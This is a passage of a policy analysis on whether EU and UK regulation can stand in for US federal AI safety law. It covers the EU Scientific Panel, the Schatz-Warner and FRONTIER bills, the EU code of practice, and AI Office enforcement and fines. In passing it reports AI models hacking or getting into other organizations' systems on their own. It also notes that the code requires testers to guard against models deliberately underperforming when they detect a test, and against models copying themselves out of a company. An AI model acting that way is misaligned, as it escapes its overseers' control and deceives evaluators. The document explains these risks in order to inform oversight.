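Counts of appointments seem to be firmer evidence. On June 1, 2026, the Commission named 60 experts to a Scientific Panel, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models and can alert the office to systemic risks. If safety organizations had shifted their work to Europe, one might expect their staff to be on the panel.

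The European Commission's online list gives each member's name and nationality but no employer, and leaves biographies and declarations of interest to a separate document. Public announcements identify where 15 of the 60 work:

| Source of the announcement | Members identified | Not already counted | Type of employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers | 10 | 10 | Universities and research institutes |
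| University of Cambridge's *CFI members appointed to EU scientific panel* | 3 | 2 | University |
| MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel* (2026) | 1 | 1 | University |
| University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026) | 1 | 1 | University |
| CAIS (2026), the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit | 1 | 1 | AI safety organization |

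That makes 14 members from universities and research institutes and one (about 7%) from a safety organization, Mantas Mazeika. A single academic network supplied ten of these 15 members, so they are not a random sample, and we can't use them to estimate how many of the other 45 come from safety organizations.

The real number is almost certainly higher than one. The members include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, a London organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, and Nicolas Moës, the panel's vice-chair, who has led The Future Society. The Commission states that most members work in academia, which means at least 31 of the 60, so safety organizations outside the universities can employ no more than 29. They probably employ fewer, since some of the remaining members work for bodies linked to the public sector. Narrowing the range from one to 29 would require going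 through the members' biographies one at a time.

They would also have to decide who belongs to a safety organization. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is the safety researcher who wrote the RUSI commentary on the Paris summit, but he counts as an academic because he works at Cambridge. Counting people by what they study rather than by employer would give a higher number, and would probably be a better guide to the advice the AI Office gets.

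Neither number would measure whether organizations moved their effort, though. Members serve for two years as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, a forum post encouraging safety researchers to apply, explained that the work consists of occasional tasks with deadlines and that members can continue their own research. Mazeika can therefore advise the AI Office without the Center for AI Safety moving any of its effort. The panel first met in person on November 23, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

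The selection rules also influenced the result. In *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), published that June, the Commission asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience and for independence from any AI provider. It reserved 80% of the places for people from the EU or the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which includes Norway and Switzerland. It also accepted no more than three nationals of any country, so few American researchers could have got in, however keen they were to work with Europe. Of the 60 members, 50 (83%) are nationals of EU or EFTA countries and two are American.

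Nationality is also a poor guide to where someone works. Mazeika is on the list as a Lithuanian, but his employer is American. According to the forum post, the rules did not seem to require applicants to live in their home country, and people from small European countries had especially good chances.

The independence rule favored nonprofits as well as universities. The regulation behind the panel, published on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, requires members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This excludes the many specialists who work for frontier developers. Without them, safety organizations would have supplied a good share of the remaining candidates even if none had changed its priorities since 2024.

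Before the appointments, *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, urged the Commission to put knowledge of frontier models ahead of national quotas, and to choose independent evaluators and think-tank experts with experience of finding dangerous capabilities. The Commission kept its nationality limits but did appoint at least some such specialists.

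A job at the AI Office itself would be better evidence of a move, because taking it would normally mean leaving another job. But Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office hires only European citizens and that applications take months. Risto Uuk told the newsletter that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The citizenship rule closes the most obvious route from a Washington think tank into European enforcement for everyone except European citizens.

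The panel gives safety researchers access to European officials that they might not otherwise have. On October 9, 2026, it held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of AI models, how well anyone can still monitor such models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chaired the panel discussing these risks for the Commission, had complained 20 months earlier that discussion of them took place in a back room in Paris. But the EU created the panel in the 2024 AI Act, while Biden was still president, and would have filled its 60 seats whoever won the American election.

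## What replacing US federal action would require

An adviser in Brussels or London can do little about an American AI model unless the government she advises can influence the company that makes it. "Filling the gap" that Washington left could also mean three different things.

Allied policy is a substitute for US federal action if it does the same job without it. For example, if the European Union made every American developer test its models for dangerous capabilities, and the companies tested the models they offer to all users, including Americans, Congress would have little reason to require the same tests. Allied policy is a complement if it adds to federal action or depends on it. For example, a US law might give a federal agency early access to new models, which the agency could share with British testers. The British work would then end if Congress repealed the law. Allied policy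 is a stopgap if it does part of the job until Washington acts.

A stopgap is easier to achieve than a substitute because it only has to prevent some harm until the federal government acts. It could delay legislation if members of Congress took it as a reason to wait, or it could make legislating easier by giving them a rule that companies had already adapted to. A stopgap can also become a complement, as a European testing duty in force in 2026 would if Congress passed a testing law in 2027.

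### The Schatz-Warner bill

Federal action can range from a press release to a ban, so a comparison needs a specific example. A good one is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Mark Warner of Virginia, introduced on September 24 (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Schatz told Grube (2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*) that AI agents were already escaping and causing real harm, and that the companies building them should not be regulating themselves.

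The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Mills puts the civil penalty at up to $250,000 per violation per day.

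On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges," and that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. He also told the Senate he was working on a catastrophic risk bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. But Everett and Gold (2026) reported the same day in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

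The bill is a demanding standard, since the US government has not met it either. An ally could fall well short of it and still do more than the US government does now with its voluntary reviews and occasional use of export controls. But safety advocates wanted binding federal rules, and the bill is a reasonable example of what those might look like.

### What a federal regulator could do

A regulator's most basic power is to obtain information, because it can do little about a model it knows nothing about. The Schatz-Warner bill would do this through safety plans, incident reports and early access. According to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the House's FRONTIER Act would add a public registry of large frontier developers, which would have to disclose their owners. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident under that act need not involve any harm, so officials would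 also hear about near misses.

Officials also need standards to judge the information by. In a September 16 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), safety and consumer organizations, including the Future of Life Institute, urged the Senate to let the government set binding standards rather than leave this to the companies. Allies have less left to do on standards than in any other area. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American states and foreign governments had already converged on four measures, including a written safety framework, its publication and an assessment of the model's risks. A federal law requiring the same documents would mainly add American enforcement.

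Testing before release is harder to compare because access to a model doesn't include the right to hold back its release. Warner's earlier bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would have developers give the model weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. But the agency would only offer guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions," according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, so a developer could still release the model without following it.

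Other proposals are stricter. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let developers deploy their most powerful models only if they took part in a Department of Energy testing program, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senate negotiators also discussed giving the federal government the power to block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. An ally would need the power to block models to match these proposals, whereas early access would be enough to match Warner's earlier bill.

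Most of the danger may arise before any release, during training or while a company uses a model internally. The Schatz-Warner bill's 45-day duty is tied to a release, so a model that a company kept to itself would not trigger it, though the board's standards and the duty to report incidents might still apply. The groups behind the September letter wanted someone to examine models before internal deployment as well. In an emergency, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, or the model's internal use, if he found an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90.

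Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considered capable of catastrophic harm. Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face on their own, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Emergency powers are probably the hardest for an ally to match. A British minister could order a company to stop serving British customers, but could not send officers to a data center in Texas to shut the system down.

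Finally, a regulator can punish developers that break its rules. A developer that skipped the 45-day wait in the Schatz-Warner bill would owe at most $11.25 million, if that counted as one violation and the penalty ran for 45 days. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, this might be a cheap way to release a model six weeks before a rival. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day would raise the total to $45 million, which is still small for such a company. An ally with larger fines could therefore deter developers more than these federal penalties would, if it managed to collect them.

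### The argument for substitution

The claim that allied governments can do this job without Washington rests on six premises, and different evidence would count against each of them.

1. Allied governments have legal or practical reach over American developers. Their laws may apply to any company that sells in their territory, and they may also control things that developers want, such as public contracts or sites for data centers. The premise is false if developers can ignore a foreign order at little cost. On September 1, 2026, according to Mills, the Commission wrote to over 30 AI developers and other AI firms to ask how they were complying with its rules. If a company refused to answer and nothing happened to it, that would be evidence against the premise.

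2. They have the skill to use that reach. This is false if their testers keep missing dangers that the developer or American officials find in the same model with similar access.

3. They are willing to use it. This is false if a government has the power and clear grounds to act against a developer, but holds back to avoid a quarrel with the company or with Washington.

4. Companies will change their conduct everywhere and not only abroad. Scholars call one version of this the Brussels effect. The premise is false if developers build a careful process for foreign regulators and leave the American one as it was.

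5. Washington will not prevent it. This is false if American threats lead an ally to drop or weaken a rule, or if the US government forbids developers to share their models or test results with foreign officials.

6. It happens early enough to matter. This is false if allied decisions usually arrive after the company has released the model, lost control of it or replaced it with a stronger one.

If British testers cannot reliably tell whether a model would escape human control, a new American board could not either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized a plan for federal regulation because the plan relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist and would take years to develop.

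The argument works only if all six premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26%. The combined chance would be somewhat higher than that because the premises are not independent. For example, a government that expects no interference from Washington will be more willing to act, so the premises about willingness and American interference are probably correlated. But this correlation also means that one hostile decision in Washington could make several premises false at once.

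No single government has to meet every requirement, since one ally might have the laws and another the best testers. This works only if the regulator can lawfully obtain the testers' findings and rely on them. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill for access may be reluctant to hand over evidence against it.

Not every function depends on every premise of the argument. If an allied institute published a flaw it had found in a model, American users could learn of the danger even if the company changed nothing. An emergency stop, however, is of little use if it applies in only one country. The argument could therefore hold for information but fail for emergency powers. Allied governments would then substitute for part of federal action and, at best, complement the rest.

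### Three test cases

A developer in California could train a model in American data centers and have only its own staff use it, to write software and design the next model. A law that applies to products on the European market might not cover that model. This case is plausible, since the September letter criticized AI companies for not being fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

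The developer presumably sells other models abroad, so an allied government could require information about the secret model as a condition of those sales. It could also protect employees in its own country who report a danger. Either route might provide information, but neither would give officials access to the training run, and the company could argue that they had no right to ask. If the model attacked a hospital in France, French officials would have a reason to act, but they might not have known about the model until then. The argument that allies can replace US action would still hold in this example if some ally had a clear right to ask about internal models and used it before anything went wrong.

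Suppose a developer sells its models in Europe and the EU imposes a new rule on it. The company can follow the rule everywhere, follow it only in Europe, or leave the European market. Following it everywhere would cost $3 billion a year, a separate European version $5 billion, and leaving $10 billion in lost profit. A company that cared only about money would follow the rule everywhere, so the EU law would also benefit Americans.

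If the EU imposed a stricter rule, such as a three-month wait before every release, rivals might get ahead, and the cost of waiting everywhere could rise to $12 billion. The company would then offer Europeans a separate, later version. If that also cost more than the $10 billion the European market is worth to it, the company would leave. The value of the European market therefore limits Europe's leverage over such a company, and the demands that matter most for safety, such as stopping a training run, may well be the most expensive to meet.

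The threat to leave may be a bluff, since the company would lose its European customers to a competitor. Several allies acting together could make leaving much more expensive. But officials who half believe the threat may soften the rule before the company has to decide. If the company did leave, Europeans would lose the model and remain exposed to cyberattacks by people elsewhere who still had it. An American developer would find it far harder to leave the United States, where it has most of its staff, investors and data centers. The US government can also force an exit, as it did with Fable in June 2026.

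The last case is a disagreement about facts. A British institute tests an unreleased American model and concludes that it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. American officials test the same model and disagree. The developer wants to release the model the following week.

The US and British governments may define danger differently. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), for instance, excludes from catastrophic risk any information that people can already find in a substantially similar form outside AI models. British officials might reply that a model that patiently explains this information is more dangerous than the documents that contain it. Or the two governments' teams may have run different tests, in which case they could exchange methods and test again, given time. The British could also be wrong, and a developer that always deferred to the most worried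 government would sometimes withhold a useful model unnecessarily.

If Britain found a model dangerous and the US government still disagreed, Britain could try to keep the model off its own market, but a virus made with it in the United States could still spread to Britain. Britain could publish its findings, but this might help an attacker and lose Britain its access to the next model. It could also try to persuade the developer in private. Under a law like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, American officials could stop a developer from deploying a model until it complied. A British finding would have the same effect only if the developer also held the model back in the United States, after its own government had said it didn't need to.

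## What the EU code of practice asks of developers

The EU's AI Act and the voluntary code of practice for following it are the closest thing any ally has to the Schatz-Warner bill. The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before releasing its model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission published the code on July 10, 2025.

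### The duties in the AI Act

Under Article 53 of the Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do. The developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk."

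Article 55 of the EU AI Act places four more duties on developers of models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that is specific to the most capable models. Developers must test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce the risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. The article does not specify how much testing is enough or how many days count as undue delay.

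The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold set in Article 51. A company training a model on 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the threshold after about 29 days. The Commission can change the threshold. It can also designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception, but it has to prove this.

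Computing power is a crude measure of danger, though a company can calculate it before training starts. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a brief for the European think tank interface, points out that the code's drafters had 5 to 15 companies in mind, while about 33 models were already over the computing threshold. The gap is smaller than it looks because one company can have several such models.

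All these duties bind companies whether or not they sign the code. A company that does not sign must devise its own "alternative adequate means of compliance" and show them to the Commission. Signing saves that work, and Soder and Prović expected companies that did not sign to face more scrutiny. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. However, under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

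Companies that disliked the drafts had another reason to accept a code, because the EU AI Act's *Article 56* allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2, 2025. The Act's duties for model developers took effect on that date and became enforceable a year later, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

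### How the code was written

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which took eleven months and four versions. Soder and Prović count more than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments, while Hill (2025) puts the number at nearly 1,000 in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Three of the experts chaired the groups behind the Safety and Security chapter: Matthias Samwald, who later joined the Scientific Panel; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

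Broadly, safety researchers pressed for independent testers, protection for whistleblowers and risk limits fixed in advance. Companies wanted to choose their own methods, protect their trade secrets and file fewer documents. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs focused on clarifying the text and making the duties proportionate. They warned that if a clause had not changed, they might not have got to it yet.

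The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final code's chapter on the subject has ten. The duties are not necessarily weaker, since drafters can merge commitments. But the final chapter also has no performance indicators, which Article 56 had suggested including "as appropriate." Their absence makes it harder to tell a diligent signatory from a careless one.

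The drafters also weakened the protection for whistleblowers. According to Soder and Prović, the final text only refers to the existing EU whistleblowing directive, which probably does not cover employees in the United States. This slightly understates the protection, because the chapter also mentions not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. But it does so only in a list of examples of a healthy "risk culture," so a company could satisfy the clause in other ways.

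Much of the chapter resembles what the leading companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft with companies' voluntary practices measure by measure. Soder and Prović note that OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety policies of the kind the code requires, though theirs were less specific. The overlap probably made the code easier to sign.

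The code was due by May 2, 2025. It came out ten weeks late, which left companies 23 days to study it before the duties took effect.

### From notification to release

Article 52 of the Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. A company in California, for example, would know this before training starts, because it has to reserve the computing power well in advance.

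The rest of the process comes from the code's Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Larkspur must approve a framework, a document on how it manages systemic risks, within four weeks of its notification and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. In the framework, Larkspur has to state when in training it will run quick tests, which capability levels would call for stronger safeguards, and when it expects its models to reach the next level. It also has to disclose whether any government influences its decisions to release models, and since June 2026 an American company might well have such influence to disclose.

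Next, Larkspur identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful people.

Larkspur must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.

Larkspur then tests the model for each risk. The testers must get as much out of the model as a capable attacker would, and guard against the model deliberately doing badly because it has detected the test. They may need a version of the model with few or no safeguards. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of these evaluations. Larkspur then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words such as "moderate."

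Independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. Larkspur can skip this if the model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe, or if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an added source of uncertainty. Who counts as qualified is not yet settled. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, almost a year after the code, the AI Office was still asking experts what to require of evaluators.

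Larkspur may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself. Suppose it decides not to release a model that raises beginners' success rate at a laboratory task by 20 percentage points or more, unless it adds safeguards. Because tests can miss things, it subtracts a safety margin of 5 points, which lowers the limit to 15. Its model raises the success rate by 12 points and passes, but would have failed with a margin of 10 points. The code requires a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk but does not give a number.

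If the model fails, Larkspur must withhold or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The safeguards might be filters on the model's inputs and outputs, or access for vetted customers only.

Larkspur also has to protect the model from theft. It must at least be able to withstand insiders, including a model trying to copy itself out of the company, and a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also defend against foreign intelligence services if it expects them to attack, which a frontier developer could hardly deny. Among other measures, it must encrypt the model's weights and keep a register of every copy. A model less capable than one that anybody can download is exempt, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

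By the day of release, Larkspur must give the AI Office a model report. The report contains Larkspur's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each evaluation. It also describes how Larkspur plans to develop the model over the next six months. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days late, as long as Larkspur submits an interim version by the day of release.

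Developers may redact from the report only what national security law requires. The US government could classify the results of a hacking test, and Larkspur, as an American company, would then have to leave them out.

The code's timing is weaker than that of the Schatz-Warner bill, which provides for 45 days of early access to the model itself. Under the code, the AI Office may get only a document, on the day of release. It will have seen the company's framework earlier, but the company alone decides whether to release the model.

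If Larkspur kept the model for its own engineers, the AI Office might never get a report on it. Signatories promise to manage risks during development and use as well as after release, but they owe the full assessment and the report only when they are about to put a model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The AI Office might still learn something indirectly, since the report on Larkspur's next public model would have to mention any plans to use other AI models to improve it.

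### After the release

Once the model is public, Larkspur has to watch for new dangers and give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It must update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one is due in less than a month.

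If the model contributes to a serious incident, the time Larkspur has for a first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | Days after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 |

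Larkspur's time to file a first report starts running once it reasonably suspects that the model was involved. It then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The deadlines for the first report are all shorter than the 30 days the Schatz-Warner bill usually allows.

The public learns much less than the AI Office. Larkspur has to publish summaries of its framework and model report only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive information.

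### Who signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. The safety chapter has little practical effect on most of the smaller signatories because it applies only to models with systemic risk.

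Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories. The Commission's list is now shorter because a few small companies have disappeared from it. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The company said that part of the code promoted safety, but that other requirements were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach."

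Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did, so its objections were presumably not limited to copyright. The US government also criticized the code and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it.

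### The disputed clauses

The safety chapter's standard for evaluations, risk modelling and much else is "at least state-of-the-art," which critics could cite as evidence that the chapter is too heavy. The code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as the methods developers already accept as the best. A company that only matched its rivals would therefore fall short, and an improvement by any one company could raise the standard for all. The code does allow simpler methods where these can conclusively rule out a risk.

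Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, told Hill that small companies had largely been left out of the drafting, and that the rules might therefore suit incumbents. Vance had made a similar argument in Paris. Barr's claim about the drafting is hard to reconcile with a process that took comments from about 1,000 participants, though participants could comment without having influence, and the chairs held separate workshops for model developers. Small companies can also file less detailed reports, and few of them train models above the threshold.

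Other critics find the code too weak, mainly because developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that deciding what counts as safe, or when to stop testing, is a choice, not a technical finding, and that developers do not have to disclose it as a choice. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would leave companies free to make their own.

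She is right that developers set the criteria, as Larkspur's safety margin shows, but signatories must justify those criteria to the AI Office and explain how they decided to proceed. Her complaint is stronger when applied to the public, who may see only a summary. Even someone with both full reports would struggle to compare two companies, since each can measure risk on its own scale. The drafters could have set common limits, but a limit that suited the models of July 2025 might have been useless for those of late 2026.

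Developers could also abuse the exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model can be any that went on the market before the chapter was published, even if it never went through the full assessment, provided there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The potential for abuse is limited because the new model must not score materially higher on relevant tests, so a company could not use a model from early 2025 to exempt a much stronger one.

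The code is also not entirely clear about who inside a company is responsible for the risks. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, managing the risks, monitoring how this is done, and checking that it is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains how to interpret these clauses and includes a checklist for companies. Signatories also discuss such questions in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. Its fourth meeting took place on July 17, 2026, two weeks before the regulator could begin to enforce the law. Signatories were still discussing their obligations under the safety and copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

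## How the EU enforces its rules on American companies

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and impose fines. Shortly before that date, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got into other organizations' systems during tests, so the Commission faced a difficult case from the start.

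The AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with developers, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice". The Commission keeps its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough.

### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The 60-member Scientific Panel can prompt the AI Office to act by sending it a "qualified alert." The law, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 90*, allows this when the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk and should carry the extra duties.

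To issue a qualified alert, the panel has to state the facts and its reasons. A simple majority of all members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, so an alert needs 31 votes. Getting those votes might be slow in an emergency, since the members have other jobs.

After informing the AI Board, where the member states are represented, the Commission may use any of its powers in response to an alert, but it does not have to. It can also act without an alert.

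### Requests for information

The European Commission can ask a developer for the documents that the AI Act requires developers to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. *Article 91* of the Act does not require the Commission to suspect a breach first, and makes no exception for documents kept in California. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

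A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

### Testing the model

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows such an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel.

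The Act mentions access to source code and access through an API, the channel by which other software uses a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change its state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer turn off any logging of what the testers do, so that the company cannot watch the test and prepare for the next one. The regulation entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the enforcement powers did.

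On paper, the Commission's access is at least as deep as in Warner's earlier bill, under which developers would have to give their model weights to the National Security Agency. But the bill's requirement would apply before every release, while the Commission must make a separate, reasoned decision each time it wants access.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and can choose members of the Scientific Panel without a further selection procedure. It must consider whether an expert had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This guards against conflicts of interest, but may count against some of the most experienced testers, because developers are among the main customers for testing.

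### Changes, withdrawal and emergency orders

The Commission can then require the developer to act. The law politely calls this a request, but a developer that ignores it can face a fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the European representative;
- safeguards against a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
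- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item in Article 93 of the AI Act, which lists the measures the Commission can request, leaves out the duties on systemic risk in Article 55, so the Commission needs an evaluation before it can order better safeguards. Article 93 does not require an evaluation for a withdrawal, only that the withdrawal be necessary and appropriate. If the article is read literally, the Commission could take a model off the market with less evidence than it would need to order a new filter, though a court would probably expect the evidence anyway.

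A developer can avoid an order by offering to change its behavior. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), an article for Lawfare, compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies make such promises and the Commission closes the case without finding that they broke the law. The Commission can make the promises legally binding. Christoph thought that these deals could produce real improvements without years of litigation, but that developers would take vague promises as a sign that the AI Office did not want a fight.

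The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, and keep a model off the European market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission only needs to find that the developer appears to have broken the Act.

This is the closest the EU comes to the emergency powers in the American bills, but the Commission needs at least an apparent infringement to act. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act against any imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer had followed every rule.

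### The size of a fine

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, fails to answer a request properly, ignores a required measure or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

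| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The maximum fine is 3% of turnover for companies with a turnover of at least €500 million. For smaller companies it is a flat €15 million, which is more than 3% of their turnover and amounts to 5% for the smallest company in the table. Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, an American developer cannot reduce the maximum by selling less in Europe.

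Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for developers that fail to answer requests or deny access, but Article 101 contains no such limit. The figure probably comes from Article 99(5), on misleading national authorities and the bodies that certify AI products, which is where the law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Decoded*, lists it.

A 1% ceiling on fines for withholding evidence would give some companies a reason to withhold it. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could risk a €200 million fine by refusing to hand over evidence that might expose it to a €600 million one. Under the actual rule, it risks €600 million either way.

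These fines are much larger than the penalties in the American bills. A fine of €600 million would be more than 50 times the $11.25 million that a developer would owe for skipping the whole waiting period in the Schatz-Warner bill. The EU can impose larger fines under other laws. Christoph notes that the maximum is 4% of turnover under the GDPR and 6% under the Digital Services Act.

Collecting a fine would take time. The Commission first has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The draft regulation allowed 14, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes, and the developer can ask to see the Commission's file. The Commission must take into account any commitments the developer made under the code of practice. The Court of Justice,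 the EU's highest court, can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

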